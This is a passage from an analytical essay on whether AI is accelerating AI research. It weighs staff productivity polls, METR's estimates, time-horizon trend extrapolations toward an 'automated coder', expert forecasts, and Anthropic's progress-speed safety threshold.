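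In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff similarly said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A twelvefold gain exceeds the tenfold gain needed for self-sustaining acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, but that calibration covered a 16-point gain, and the newer models have presumably gained more.

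The agreement between Cotra's estimate and the polls is less impressive than it looks. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much, a threefold gain in results would need about a fivefold gain in labour instead of a ninefold one.

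### What the two claims predict for this period

The parity claim, that AI adds little before parity, implies that progress should have changed little while Claude led only a quarter of the research and did none of it alone. METR's central estimate is that progress became 1.9 times as fast overall. If that is right and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is a large effect. At METR's lower plausible figure of 1.3, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which a defender of the claim could reasonably call little. The central estimate is hard to reconcile with the parity claim, but the evidence isn't good enough to rule the claim out.

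A jump could still happen at parity. If agents do spend 80 per cent of their time waiting for people, agents that needed no supervision could do up to five times as much work in the same hours. They would use more compute, which might then become the bottleneck. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Research could accelerate substantially before parity, and again when people no longer have to approve each step.

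The shortfall claim is harder to test because progress would look normal until researchers reached the difficult step. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because the trends show no sign of flattening. But in the apple-picking example, progress was still strong two years before the discoveries ran out. METR's view carries more weight because it had access to internal data. It saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study.

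Until about 2025, the trend in AI progress showed what human researchers could do largely by themselves. AI's role in the research has since grown, so if unaided people would have got stuck in 2026, AI may have helped them past the obstacle without anyone noticing. Continued progress is still evidence that AI will keep improving, but it is no longer strong evidence about the limits of human ability.

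A stall could also affect only part of AI's development. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Agents might then make training more and more efficient while nobody works out how to build a system that learns quickly in an unfamiliar job. Throughout this period, an index made of tasks with clear answers could rise at double speed. They also think a narrow system might discover such a learning method, so the gap between narrow and broad capabilities might not last.

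### Turning parity into a date

Extending a trend line to "human parity" requires a measurable definition of parity. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. People might still have to choose the research directions, so this milestone falls short of human parity in research.

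The group's forecasts rely heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Forecasters estimate how fast the time horizon doubles, decide what time horizon an automated coder would need, and calculate when the trend would reach it. In April 2026, the group put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Anthropic puts it at roughly four months, down from seven in earlier years.

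The choice of task length matters as much as the doubling time. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time in March 2026. As an illustration, the table extends that figure to tasks that take one and ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year.

| Task length required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
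| Ten working years | Summer 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The starting point is uncertain too, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours. Extending the trend line also assumes that no step on the way is too hard for the people and AI systems doing the research, so these dates aren't evidence against the shortfall claim.

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Forecasters had been more cautious in a METR study published in August 2025. The typical expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the combined growth rate of compute and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029, and the typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8 per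 cent. Cotra says that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For it to compound, each gain in AI must keep producing enough further improvement, and one year of data from one company can't establish that this will happen.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold based on the speed of progress, which avoids the need to define parity. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks METR's results show that the company has already crossed it. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
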